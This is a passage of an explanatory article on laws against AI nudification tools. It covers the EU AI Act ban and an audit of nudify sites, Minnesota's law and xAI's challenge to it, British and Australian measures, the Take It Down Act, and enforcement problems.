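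If the ban does apply, a licence that forbids fake nudes would be weak evidence, because the developer cannot show that anyone obeys it. The developer would need to point to a step it took before release, such as removing pornography from the training data. It would also argue that users have to modify the model before it will generate fake nudes of a real person. It is unclear whether that modification is "significant". Training a LoRA, the small add-on file for one person's likeness, takes some skill, but loading one someone else trained takes very little.

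A developer that cannot recall its model files has a lighter duty to correct misuse, because the correction only has to be reasonable given how it released the system. This partly answers the open-source objection. Anyone who adds a pornographic LoRA to the model and opens a website becomes the provider of a new system, whose purpose would be obvious.

### Ten nudify sites on the first day

The ban had little visible effect on the morning it began to apply. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports an audit of the ten most-visited nudify sites, conducted for Indicator by Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz of the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. Nine of the ten were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total.

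The researchers gave ten sites a photorealistic, AI-generated picture of a woman. No site rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites seemed to rely mainly on consent checkboxes and pop-up warnings to comply with the law.

Using a synthetic picture meant that the researchers did not undress a real person, but it also limits what the test proves. The ban protects identifiable people, and the woman in the picture does not exist, so none of the six nudes was itself banned. A site might also have a check that works only on real photos, such as one that compares faces with those of celebrities. An operator could also claim that its software recognised the picture as artificial and let it through. That claim is hard to believe from a site that asks customers to confirm that the person in the photo consented, but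 this test cannot rule it out.

The results are better evidence that these sites do not verify consent before making an image. To verify it, a site would have to require something from the person depicted, such as an identity document or a live video, and the six apparently produced a nude without it. The test is weaker evidence about the other four, which could have checked for consent after payment.

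Mantzarlis suggests that regulators need either a full view of how the sites process uploaded photos or legal protection for tests that use real images donated for the purpose. Donated photos would solve most of the problem, because the site would not know that the volunteer had agreed to the test and should therefore refuse until it had asked her.

The audit also found suppliers that authorities could approach. The sites still relied on companies such as Cloudflare and Google. At least two sent customers' photos to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Those two sites are the likely providers under the ban. Alibaba's legal position would depend on the unsettled questions about open models and on whether the sites had altered Qwen.

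### Minnesota's ban without a safeguards defence

Minnesota's legislature passed its law almost unanimously, and the governor signed it in May 2026. *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program to "allow a user" to nudify an image with it, or to nudify images for users. Nudifying means adding an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it belonged to that person. The law also forbids anyone to advertise a service that does either.

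The law does not expressly require that the owner knew of the misuse or intended it, and it has no exception for consent and no defence for an owner with good safeguards. Read literally, it puts the owner of a photo editor in breach if a woman uses the editor to make a realistic nude of herself, and she could sue over the picture. A court might avoid such results by deciding that an owner who tries hard to block fake nudes does not "allow" them, which would make safeguards relevant to liability.

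Minnesota's law also uses the definition of an intimate part from the state's sexual offence statutes, which includes the groin and inner thigh. A fake swimsuit picture could therefore fall under the Minnesota law, though not under the EU ban.

Minnesota exempts products that require a user's "technical skill". This protects ordinary image-editing software, in which someone has to paint a fake body by hand, but not a button in the same program that does it automatically. A downloadable model might qualify if running it takes enough individual skill and judgment, so its developer could have a better defence than the owner of a hosted editor with strong filters.

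The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, which is 20 times the basic penalty under California's AB 621. People depicted in the images can sue for up to three times their actual damages, and for punitive damages.

### xAI's challenge

xAI sued three days before the law took effect on 1 August, arguing that it was an overbroad restriction on speech. In September a federal judge, Donovan Frank, refused to suspend the law during the case. He ruled that xAI had waited too long to ask for emergency relief and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). He also found "without hesitation" that the balance of the two sides' interests favoured the state, as Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports.

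The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold on 2 October while xAI's case continues. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), citing CBS Minnesota, reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. It is therefore unclear whether the judges doubted that the law was constitutional, disagreed with Frank about the delay, or simply wanted to keep things as they were during the appeal.

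xAI told the appeals court that its image generator has "rigorous protections" against making sexualised images of real people. In the EU that claim would be central to the company's defence, and an authority could test it. Under Minnesota's wording it is irrelevant once a user succeeds. This makes the law simpler to enforce, but it also strengthens xAI's objection, because a company that has done everything practical could still owe half a million dollars for one image.

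MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* had predicted trouble under the US First Amendment, which protects free speech, because the law regulates access to software instead of unlawful conduct. An exception for consent and a defence for reasonable safeguards would probably have made the law easier to defend.

### Britain's criminal offences

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026, in a section headed *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a thing "for use as" such a generator. The ministers' *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) described the clause as a ban on nudification tools. The Home Office published guidance for police on the offence in October 2026.

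The words "for use as" suggest that a tool's purpose matters more than its capabilities. They resemble "designed or marketed for use" in the Hoffman Estates drug ordinance. On that reading, a general editor that occasionally fails would not qualify, but a site called "undress anyone" would, regardless of its terms. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes the offence more broadly, as covering a tool or service that "can generate" such images. The difference matters because almost any image model can generate a nude if somebody removes its filters. A court would apply the statute, not the factsheet.

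A second offence, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, covers possessing such a tool as well as making or supplying one, so it can apply to a user who keeps one on his own computer. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. In July 2026 the official text still marked this offence as not yet in force.

### Australia's regulator and a British company

In September 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, formally warned a British company that ran popular nudify services. It said the services breached Australia's mandatory industry rules because they lacked adequate protection against the creation of child sexual exploitation material. Compliance with those rules depends on what a company did to reduce the risk, so eSafety did not have to prove that the company wanted the abuse. The company withdrew its services from Australia two months later, without a criminal prosecution.

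The Australian government also announced in September 2025 that it would work to make technology companies block access to nudify apps and undetectable stalking tools. Like AB 621, that plan puts part of the burden on gatekeepers.

### The Take It Down Act

The main US federal law on fake nudes, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, applies after someone has made one. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC enforces that duty.

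A law against publication helps a woman whose fake nude is spreading on a social network. It does much less to restrict the tool that made the image, since returning a picture to one customer may not count as publishing it. But it also creates fewer difficulties for the makers of general tools, who do not have to predict what a user might create.

The EU is weaker on removal. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) point out that EU law sets no fixed removal deadline, while Britain now has a 48-hour rule too. They searched 200 sites that host or produce sexualised fakes for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament, and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to such material. Only eight, all women, appeared in fakes that were still online. Another 22 had pages on "gateway" sites, which put a link to a nudify app beside a politician's biography or portrait.

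The EU ban may not cover those gateway sites, because someone who only links to a nudify app neither provides an AI system nor uses one. Minnesota's ban on advertising probably would cover them. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to extend its enforcement to gateway sites.

### Vague standards and speech

Developers can reasonably complain that the EU's second test is vague. If an editing tool blocks 99% of attempts to undress someone, its developer cannot know in advance whether that "sufficiently" reduces the risk. The European Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines for the new bans until 8 January 2027, so companies will have to comply for at least five weeks before final guidelines exist.

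A numerical limit on failure rates would cause other problems. A company could pass by choosing easy test prompts, and a failure rate that is excellent in 2026 might be too high two years later. Courts already apply words like "reasonable" in negligence cases without a numerical standard. The uncertainty is worst for small developers of general tools, who can't afford much testing, and authorities could reduce it by publishing sample tests. It doesn't affect operators of undressing sites, because their products are meant to do what the law forbids.

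The strength of the speech objection depends heavily on how each law is written. The EU's legislators argue that their ban is a justified limit on free expression because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, excludes consensual images and requires only reasonable safeguards from makers of general tools. The ban has no exception for satire, so an artist would need a prime minister's consent to make a realistic nude of them. That is a real but small loss, because the artist could still draw a caricature.

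To avoid the fine, a cautious company could set its filters to block more than the law requires, including medical pictures, classical nudes and swimwear. Users have no obvious way to challenge a refusal. The exclusions in recital 12 let companies allow such images but give them no incentive to do so.

### Operators abroad and unprepared authorities

Nudify operators can also ignore a European fine from abroad. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, the association of hotlines that take reports of child abuse images, notes that the AI Act can apply to foreign providers that put their systems on the EU market. Collecting a fine from them is much harder, as San Francisco's difficulty serving its lawsuit suggests. The sites in the December audit depended on well-known hosting and sign-in companies, which are easier to find, but the ban does not apply to those companies. Shultz and colleagues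 propose due-diligence duties for app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars. For now, the Commission is using the Digital Services Act to question the largest platforms.

Enforcement is also likely to be slow. National authorities share the work with the AI Office, the Commission's department for the AI Act, and according to the regulation, countries have been late in setting up their part. The AI Office has exclusive power over most systems made by the same company or group as the model they run on, and over AI built into very large platforms. Grok inside X fits both descriptions. National authorities, which are the newest and least prepared enforcers, normally handle small sites that run someone else's model, and the operators of those sites are the hardest to find.

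People can also go directly to court or complain to an authority, which gives victims some recourse if the regulator is slow. But a victim would still have to find out which site made her picture and who runs it. The Commission's online complaint tool covers only systems within the AI Office's remit, so it would not help her with most small sites.
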